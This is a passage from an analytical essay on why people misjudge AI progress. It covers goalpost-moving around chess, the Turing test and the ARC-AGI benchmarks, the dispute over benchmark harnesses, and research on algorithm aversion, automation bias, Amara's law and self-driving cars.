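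He had a good reason to change his mind. Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it couldn't do anything except play chess. If skill at chess implied general intelligence, Deep Blue should have been able to do other things too. Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that people largely abandoned chess as a measure of intelligence once engines could outplay masters by "mechanical exploration of game trees".

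But even if Hofstadter was justified in changing the test, he had still underestimated AI. He expected machines to become unbeatable at chess only once they had general intelligence, but they did so without it.

Second Thoughts generalises from chess to problems whose full extent people discover only by solving parts of them. Self-driving cars encountered windblown rubbish only once they could stay in their lane, and fire crews only after many more miles. Nobody seems to have foreseen that pranksters would stop the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete. If human-level AI is a problem of this kind, forecasts of its arrival will tend to be too early, because they leave out work that nobody has discovered yet. Forecasts for a single task will sometimes be too late, because the task turns out not to need general intelligence. This fits the record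 since 2021 fairly well, as benchmark forecasts were mostly too low and several dates for human-level AI were too early.

The essay's author, writing when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, was also changing a test. Five years earlier, the author wrote, almost anyone would have said that top marks in an advanced high-school biology exam required substantial reasoning, but GPT-4 apparently got them with shallow reasoning and vast knowledge. The author wrote that such exams don't test knowledge of the surrounding context or long, creative work with revisions, and suggested that language models might not manage such work soon. By early 2026, METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours on software tasks. The author had found a real gap, and machines closed much of it within three years. The author had also doubted that larger models alone would be enough, which may have been right, because companies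 began training models to reason in the meantime.

### Passing for human

Alan Turing proposed the most famous test of machine intelligence in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to deserve discussion, and offered this game instead. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. In a 1952 radio discussion, he guessed more cautiously that it would take at least 100 years for a machine to stand a chance if interrogators could ask anything.

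Turing considered a failure on his test inconclusive, because a machine might think in a way too unlike ours to pass. He said this needn't trouble us if some machine could play the imitation game well. A pass was what mattered to him, so he would not have called the test merely necessary for thinking.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the game as a controlled experiment. Each interrogator talked for five minutes with a person and one of four systems at the same time, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it over the real person 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, which had the same instructions, 56% of the time, which is not significantly different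 from an even split. They picked GPT-4o, which did not have those instructions, 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

Critics point to ELIZA's result. If a program that turns statements into questions can win nearly a quarter of the time, they argue, the interrogators can't have questioned it very hard, and five minutes of small talk may measure charm more than thought. They object to how the test is run, and people raised the same objection long before GPT-4.5. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. Both sides of that bet therefore accepted the longer test that some people demand today.

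The philosopher Ned Block raised a deeper objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass the test but have no more intelligence than a jukebox. Citing Block now isn't moving the goalposts, because he rejected the test when no machine was close to passing it. But nobody could build his machine, because there are far too many possible conversations to store. GPT-4.5 must have passed in some other way, so Block's argument shows only that a pass doesn't guarantee intelligence.

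Klowden, who studies art, and Tao, a mathematician, accept that language models have "effectively passed" Turing's test and that the test has lost its status. For now, they suggest another marker, the ability to explain and defend the creative process behind a new proof or artwork. They also ask whether people would have to move the goalposts again if AI managed that too. To their credit, they named their test before machines had passed it, but they didn't specify a pass mark or a judge, so people could argue indefinitely about whether a machine had passed.

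### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, tried to define intelligence in a way that a chess program couldn't satisfy. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined it as efficiency at acquiring new skills. He built a benchmark, now known as ARC-AGI-1, from puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule. The solver sees a few examples, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is unique, so memorising old ones shouldn't help much.

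According to gus1365199, the best systems at the time scored around 5%, while people got nearly everything right. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024. In March 2025 ARC Prize, a foundation set up by Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, launched ARC-AGI-2, which kept the format but required solvers to interpret symbols and combine several rules. That year 1,455 teams entered a contest on the new puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 95%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

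ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The scoring depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level,

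score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

so a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%, not 10%. ARC Prize planned to cut models off at five times the human count, which would give any completed level at least 4%. Scores below 1% therefore suggest that the models of March failed most levels outright. The formula also makes later progress look steep, because a model that finishes every level at the limit needs only a fivefold gain in efficiency to go from 4% to 100%.

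ARC Prize has announced at least one harder test well before machines passed the current one, which counts against seeing ARC-AGI-2 as goalpost-moving, even though it came out three months after o3's success. In *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), a talk recorded when ARC-AGI-2 was new, Chollet already discusses ARC-AGI-3. According to the talk's description, a high score on any of these benchmarks doesn't show that a system is an AGI.

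The newer versions also distinguish between systems that the older ones cannot. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which ARC Prize listed in November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026) compares 82 approaches across the three versions and reports falling performance as its central finding.

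### One model, two scores

A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. At launch, ARC Prize barred custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of people who write software for it. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

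OpenAI objected that the official harness handicapped its models by discarding their reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old material instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's new score as 38.3%, against 7.8% on the official leaderboard. That is nearly a fivefold rise, whereas OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

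Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were still off limits, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if testers reported the settings and the cost. When ARC Prize tested Astra in September, it therefore published two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" that uses OpenAI's memory settings, at a cost of $18,817. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none.

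In this case the testers changed the rules after seeing results, and the change helped the machines. They had a reason that didn't depend on who would benefit, since a person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a move ago. They also kept the old measurement, because they believe that a future AGI should be able to manage with only the notes it chooses to keep. On the standard harness the record rose as follows:

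| Listed in 2026 | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The last figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on this harness and 100% with the adapter. So whether machines have saturated ARC-AGI-3 depends on which harness one accepts. Many reports ignored this distinction. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that a widely repeated jump from 7.8% to 99.9% compared Sol on one harness with Astra on the other, and that TNW had made the same comparison itself.

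Even the smaller jump is remarkable. In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Sol's 7.8% was both scandalously bad, because people reliably score above 90%, and scandalously good, because GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% three months earlier. He wrote that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued. Astra, with the adapter, saturated it in two months.

ARC Prize had made a more cautious prediction before launch, that machines would need far more exploration than people even when they could finish a game. Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its prediction had not held for the leading models. The benchmark's scores at launch used a harder standard than the median, the second-best of ten first-time players.

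A commenter on Alberto's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, argued that ARC-AGI can refute human-level intelligence but not confirm it, so even a score of 100% would be irrelevant. The commenter's reason was that companies prepare models by building large collections of similar games. If they do, a high score is weaker evidence that a model can learn something new, and keeping the test games private wouldn't fully solve the problem. But the commenter offered no evidence that this explains Astra's result. And by Bayes' theorem, anyone who took a score of 0.4% as evidence against machine intelligence has to count 99.9% as at least some evidence for it.

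### False summits and shrinking gaps

gus1365199 argues that some abilities turn out to be false summits. A false summit looks like the top of a mountain until a climber reaches it and sees higher ground behind, though the mountain was always that high. To recognise false summits, gus1365199 borrows a method from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Ptolemaic astronomers kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding epicycles to explain how the planets moved. These accounted for old observations but failed to predict new phenomena. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Newtonian astronomers also saved their theory with an addition, an unseen planet. But they calculated where it had to be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there.

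gus1365199 puts ARC-AGI with the Newtonians, because each version specifies a missing ability and provides a way to look for it. The comparison is a little generous. Galle could easily have found nothing, whereas ARC Prize's designers search for tasks that machines fail. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes its target as what is feasible for humans but still out of reach for AI. A search like that will find a gap if one exists, but it can't tell anyone how long the gap will last.

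A criterion that someone states late can still be sincere, because people sometimes notice a criterion only when a machine seems about to meet all the others. A student in gus1365199's seminar had made friends with people entirely through text online. The prospect of AI friends made the student notice an assumption behind those friendships, that if one friend travelled near the other, they would meet. Nobody had listed this as part of friendship, but the student would have felt hurt if a friend had visited the area without saying so.

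The opposing worry takes its name from the "god of the gaps". Critics object that believers who find God in whatever science can't yet explain have a God who shrinks with every discovery. A person who locates human intelligence in whatever machines can't yet do has the same problem. Turing encountered this attitude in 1950 and listed things people told him a machine would never do, including having a sense of humour, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, limited and built for a single purpose.

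Each change to the test may be reasonable, but the pattern is still a warning about the next task. Machines learned to play chess, pass exams and solve puzzles without the general intelligence those tasks seemed to require, so we should suspect that the next task doesn't require it either. This doesn't settle whether machines are intelligent, but it is a reason to expect them to master the next task sooner than seems likely. There are exceptions, such as self-driving cars, which took far longer than their makers promised.

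A revision deserves more trust if its author stated the new test before anyone knew how machines would do on it, as Block and Kapor did. The new test should also measure something the old one missed. People can check this by looking for systems, such as Inkling 2 Small, that pass one test and fail the other. Finally, the author should say what would change their mind, as Chollet did in December 2024 when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

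ARC-AGI-4 may make that commitment harder to keep. Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to launch it in early 2027 and to test invention, meaning the creation of new ideas. Chollet will have kept his standard if ordinary people can do the tasks. If only exceptional people can, ARC Prize will have raised the standard, because a machine's failure will no longer show that it lacks something ordinary people have.

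Marcus does fairly well by these criteria. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but denied that its success on ARC-AGI proved it was an AGI. He pointed to ten tasks on which he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had bet at the end of 2024, and said that as far as he knew no AI had managed any of them. He can't have chosen those tasks to exclude Astra, which didn't exist yet. His other prediction, that Astra would have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world, is harder to test, because every system has some problems.

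A critic can also add a criterion without taking back any credit. In a review of Astra's successor, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi wrote that it had very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted. Thezvi was making a new complaint about a machine that had passed the old tests, but still credited it with the intelligence that Tesler's critics would have denied.

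### Lowering the bar

Enthusiasts can move goalposts too, by replacing a hard test with an easier one that a machine happens to pass. Claims about AGI are especially open to this because the definitions differ so much:

| Source | What a system must do to count as AGI |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter of 2018 | Work with a high degree of autonomy and outperform people at most economically valuable work |
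| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can |
| LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost |

In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published an essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They emphasised the word "general" and argued that models already qualified, despite their many flaws, because they could handle a wide range of subjects and tasks. This is a low bar, but they stated it plainly, so a reader who preferred a higher one could still agree with them about what the models could do.

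OpenAI's claim for Astra is harder to defend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as having saturated ARC-AGI-3, and TNW writes that the company declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. The choice of harness was reasonable, since OpenAI had argued for those settings in July, before launching Astra. But ARC Prize had said when it released the benchmark that saturating it wouldn't prove AGI, and Knoop wrote after Astra's result that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

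OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, which these games don't measure. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no score for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did better than its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks, but worse on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic importance. If OpenAI now counts success at unfamiliar games as AGI, it has replaced its stated test with one that Astra was known to pass.

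Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher whom gus1365199 quotes, thinks the term "AGI" was more useful when such systems were far off and a rough meaning was enough. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others', which makes forecasts of AGI easy to score wrongly. For example, OpenAI's claim of September 2026 and the LEAP experts' median date of 2050 concern different achievements, so the 24-year gap between them is misleading.

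## Disappointing early versions

Many people judge AI by the first system they tried. Caplan changed his mind about ChatGPT after a reader gave its successor the same exam, but most people who give up on a chatbot have no one to test the next version for them.

This explanation claims that people try an early or weak version of a product, form a low opinion of it, and keep that opinion while the product improves. It involves four steps:

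1. A person tries a system, or watches it at work.
2. The system fails in a way the person notices.
3. The person concludes that it would fail at other tasks too.
4. The person never tries a later version, or judges the later version by the old opinion.

A low opinion of an early version may be fair at first, but it becomes an underestimate as it goes out of date, which happens quickly in AI. If time horizons double every six months, as they roughly did between GPT-3 and GPT-5, an opinion formed 18 months ago describes a system with an eighth of the current horizon.

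### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists were studying how people react to machines' mistakes long before ChatGPT. Algorithm aversion means losing more confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err than in a person who made the same error. The algorithm can be as simple as a formula that predicts students' grades. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total.

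In the first experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Before the main task, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the correct answers, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

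The model was the better bet in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it. Those who had seen both sets of predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

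Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched it make predictions. Participants' confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had already made some, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence in the model fell more, even though its mistakes were smaller than the participants' own.

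In the largest experiment, people who had watched the model lost confidence in it but still greatly overestimated it. They expected it to rank about 15 of the 50 states exactly right, when its actual accuracy implied about six. The control group expected 30. Watching the model therefore brought people's expectations closer to the truth, which complicates what otherwise looks like good evidence that people underestimate machines after seeing them fail.

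Participants in that experiment who saw both sets of predictions guessed that the model was typically wrong by 6.5 places and that they were wrong by 8.3. They were right about their own error and overestimated the model's, which was about 4.4, but they still knew the model was better. Even among people who expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would, only 55% of those who had seen it at work bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. Some algorithm aversion is therefore reluctance to rely on a machine that people believe is better, rather than underestimation of the machine.

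*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), however, reported that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from other people. The paper points out that researchers often cite the 2015 experiments as evidence of how much people use algorithms in general, although those experiments tested how people respond after seeing an algorithm err. Both findings can be true if people trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust when they see it make a mistake.

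*AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by a wider margin (0.50 standard deviations, against 0.27 for AI). This shows how a low opinion of AI affects people's choices, but not where the opinion came from.

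Aversion is also hard to measure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted every rejection of correct AI advice as algorithm aversion, and found similar rates among the American public (45.1%) and at the West Point military academy (44.4%). It acknowledges that some of these people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

Fairly small changes can make people more willing to use an algorithm. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on such remedies and found a modest average effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting worked best, with an effect of 0.55, and the researchers think telling people how many others found the algorithm useful is promising. These results suggest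 that a first failure doesn't permanently determine whether people will use an algorithm.

### From one mistake to the next

Unlike a statistical model that only predicts students' success, a chatbot can attempt almost any task that involves text, so its users have to guess from a few answers how it would do on everything else.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 guesses about whether a language model would answer a question correctly, covering 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated the model's chance of answering one question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that did change people's estimates, and trained a program to predict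 when this would happen. The program predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one.

The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour would be unlikely to change people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would. This is sensible reasoning about a person, since someone who can't answer the easy question probably can't answer the hard one.

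Problems that are hard for people aren't always hard for AI, as Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) show in *Human Learning about AI*. They gave ChatGPT 414 mathematics problems from an international school test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants who predicted its results still expected it to struggle with the problems people find hard, though about half as strongly as participants who predicted another person's results. Participants also lowered their expectations more when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

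Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether this affects people's use of a real product, a parenting-advice chatbot called Dewey. Dewey sometimes misunderstands questions. When a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

The researchers showed 905 current and expectant parents some of Dewey's real failures. One group saw understandable mistakes and the other saw strange ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds equally useless. Participants could then choose a link to Dewey or a link to articles on parenting. In the first group 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% in the second. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use it. These were about 15 people and six people, so the difference in actual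 use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

Raters found most of Dewey's answers very useful, so some parents turned down a good product because its errors looked strange. The experiment comes close to demonstrating the first three steps of the explanation. However, the researchers had selected the failures, and a parent trying Dewey at home would probably have seen a good answer first.

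The same reasoning can make people overestimate AI. If a system solves a problem that most people find hard, someone who judges it as they would a person will expect it to solve easy ones too. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI was better at the hard problems and worse at the easy ones. At the end, 34% still chose the AI for both kinds when it had a name and typed its answers like a person, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

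Vafa and colleagues also found that people were too confident in the strongest models. In a simulation, they compared predictions of what people would expect with the answers of eight language models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. When mistakes were penalized heavily, it narrowly came last, because people expected it to succeed on questions it got wrong.

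These experiments show that people judge AI by human standards, which makes them misjudge it in both directions. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly found that people's predictions of what an AI would choose were closer to the average human choice than to the AI's own. This habit leads to underestimation only if people mostly see AI fail at easy things. As Dreyfuss and Raux note, ChatGPT passed an MBA exam but couldn't count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Someone could easily overrate or underrate it depending on which of these they heard about first.

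The latest experiment raises doubts about whether mistakes on easy tasks matter so much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. They bid less after seeing more failures, but whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

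The size of the bids is also informative. If someone expects the tool to succeed with probability *p*, and ignores risk and effort, the chance to use it is worth *p* × 50 cents:

| Failures seen out of ten | Value at the success rate shown | Average bid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

By this standard, participants underestimated the tool most when it had failed least. Four extra failures reduced its value by 20 cents but lowered bids by only 6 cents, so people reacted too little to mistakes rather than too much. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, though, and may reasonably have doubted they could do it well.

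### Whether people look again

None of these experiments gave people a weak version of a system and later offered them a better one. Dietvorst and colleagues used the same statistical model throughout, so participants who rejected it lost money, but their opinion of it wasn't out of date. The explanation's most distinctive claim, that people don't revise their opinion when the product improves, therefore has the least direct evidence.

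There are several reasons to think it happens anyway. Participants in the 2015 experiments thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right, since the model was a fixed formula. But someone who believes the same of chatbots has no reason to try one again, and will miss the improvements that companies make every few months. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists inflated initial expectations and doubt about whether algorithms learn from mistakes among the possible causes of aversion.

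People who stop using a system stop seeing evidence about it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a mathematical model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, because they don't experiment enough and their checks give them a biased sample of its work.

An old opinion of AI can persist even after someone looks at its work again. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the reasoning in two texts on the same topic, one of them written by AI. The texts had no labels, but about nine in ten participants worked out which one was by AI. Participants with a higher general opinion of AI's reasoning tended to rate its text higher. However, in the first part of the study they gave that opinion after reading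 the texts, so a bad text may have lowered their opinion of AI, rather than a low opinion of AI lowering their rating of the text.

There is little data on how often people retry AI tools. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 survey by WalkMe, a software company, in which 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done the task by hand, while another 33% hadn't used AI at all. In a 2025 survey by GoTo, another software company, 62% of employees considered AI significantly overhyped, and 86% admitted they weren't using AI tools to their full potential. So at least some employees must have called AI overhyped without fully exploring what it could do. But we can't tell from these figures how many people gave up after a bad experience, and how many never started or had a good reason to work by hand.

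Some people have also used a weaker version without realising it. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, ChatGPT offered it only to paying subscribers, and free users mostly had an older model until May 2024. Microsoft's Bing offered GPT-4 for free, but people had to know that. If two people said in 2023 that they had tried ChatGPT, one might have used the system that got a D from Caplan and the other the system that got an A.

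Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others argue that people's opinions of AI depend on which version they have used. That is plausible, but a survey in which subscribers rated AI more highly than free users did wouldn't establish it, because people who already think highly of AI are more likely to subscribe. A company could test this by giving a random group of free users its best model for a month, then asking them and the other free users what AI can do.

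Even if Karpathy is right, disappointing early versions can't explain all the underestimates. Participants in the 2022 tournament finished their forecasts before ChatGPT existed. They were predicting benchmark scores, and the organisers told them in the questions what to look up, so a bad experience with a chatbot is unlikely to have affected their forecasts much.

### When people trust AI too much

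A disappointing early version can only put people off if they notice its failures, and often they don't. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Qi and Wang cite evidence that incorrect AI output has led radiologists to abandon diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. They also describe a trial by METR in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards the programmers still believed the tools had saved them time.

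Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes experiments in which about 500 people worked on reasoning problems from the American law school admission test, half of them with AI. Most of the AI users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question. They were mostly settling for its first answer, so this doesn't show that people refuse to give AI a second chance.

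This mistake is easy to make with language models because their errors can look like good work. In Cun and colleagues' study, the AI-written text cited research that didn't exist, yet participants who preferred that text praised its evidence.

Overestimating AI may also do more damage at work than underestimating it, though this result comes from Qi and Wang's mathematical model rather than from actual firms. In the model, employees who underrate an AI put too much effort into each project, so a better AI still helps the firm, but more slowly. Employees who overrate it cut their effort too far, and over some range a more capable AI leaves the firm worse off.

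Someone can rely too heavily on today's AI and still underestimate next year's. A student who copies every answer from a chatbot may have no view about how fast chatbots are improving. Automation bias is strong evidence against the claim that people in general distrust AI, but only weak evidence about their forecasts.

### Predicting from what AI can do now

People who test every new model the day it comes out can also underestimate what comes next. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters go wrong when they assume future AI will be a better version of present AI.

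He gives several examples. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in procedures or rules. Systems that learn from examples soon made that view obsolete. Later, economists came to see AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which described the systems of the mid-2010s well but not the chatbots and image generators that followed. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, published a table of what AI could and couldn't do that didn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions.

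Erdil accuses the economist Daron Acemoglu of the same mistake. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect 20% of tasks, and automation would be worthwhile for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. On these tasks firms would save 30% of labour costs, or about 15% of total costs. The result is

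0.046 × (1/0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.8%

Erdil thinks this is reasonable for "LLMs, but better". However, he thinks AI will also learn to do many things it can't do at all today, and that most of the economic gains will come from those.

For such tasks, Erdil suggests starting from the human brain, which shows that they are possible with a certain amount of computing power. AI developers can already match the brain's estimated computing power and, on most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take between the computation developers have used so far, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a ceiling for what evolution could have used. He gives every power of ten in that range the same chance. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of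 success. Because his assumptions may be wrong, he halves this to a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he considers conservative.

The figure depends heavily on those assumptions. If developers had used only 10²⁶ operations so far, the low end of Erdil's own estimate, the chance before halving would be 16%. Simon also had the brain as proof that human-level intelligence was possible when he wrongly predicted in 1965 that machines would reach it within twenty years. Erdil can at least point out that Simon didn't have the computing power.

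Erdil's criticism of other forecasters is more convincing than his own forecast. He chose examples in which AI gained abilities nobody had listed, but there are also abilities that people expected and AI still lacks, such as housework. Still, his examples show that a list of what AI can't do now is a poor guide to what it won't do in ten years. Erdil accepts that extending past trends often works better for tasks AI can already do to some extent, which include most of the benchmarks in the forecasting record.

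### Amara's law and the hype cycle

Many writers expect disappointment with a new technology to be followed by surprise. They often quote Amara's law, that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The law is named after Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. It is uncertain when he first said it, and the idea is older. In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

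Exponential growth bias could produce this pattern if people are also too optimistic at the start. Suppose they expect a technology's effect to grow by 10 units a year, but it is actually 2^*t* after *t* years. After three years they expect 30 and get 8, so they are disappointed. After six years the two nearly match, at 60 and 64, and after ten years they expect 100 and get 1,024.

To confirm Amara's law, researchers would need to find that forecasts of the same quantity were too high for a near date and too low for a distant one. The opposite pattern would count against it. Researchers would also have to decide in advance how long the short run lasts, because otherwise a defender can always say that the long run hasn't started.

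The AI record so far doesn't fit Amara's law very well. Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores one or two years ahead have mostly been too low, and Simon's twenty-year forecast was much too high. However, the law is about effects, and benchmarks measure capability. Forecasters who expected AI to have little short-run effect on the economy were right, so they didn't make the overestimate that the law predicts. Nobody can check the law's long-run prediction for AI yet.

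Since 1995, the consulting firm Gartner has published a similar idea as a curve called the hype cycle. It shows expectations of a new technology rising to a "peak of inflated expectations", falling into a "trough of disillusionment", and then gradually recovering as people learn what the technology is good for. On this account, someone who tries an early version and gives up is contributing to the trough, and will be proved wrong.

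But most technologies don't follow the curve. The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. By that estimate, a disappointed user who writes off a technology is right more often than not. The curve also has no fixed timescale, so nobody can use it to predict whether a disappointing technology will recover.

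### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars disappointed people and then improved. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin only in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

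Waymo's service then grew quickly. The company reported about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, which is a doubling every seven months. People who concluded in 2020 from the missed deadlines that driverless taxis were still decades away were badly wrong, as were people who had believed the deadlines.

This history fits Amara's law better than it fits the explanation about early versions. People came to doubt self-driving cars because they heard promises, saw the dates pass, and read about crashes. Hardly anyone did so after riding in a bad one. The number of rides also measures adoption, and Waymo chooses the cities it operates in. Taxis in a limited number of cities don't refute a sceptic who said in 2018 that no car would soon be able to drive itself anywhere a person can, in any weather.

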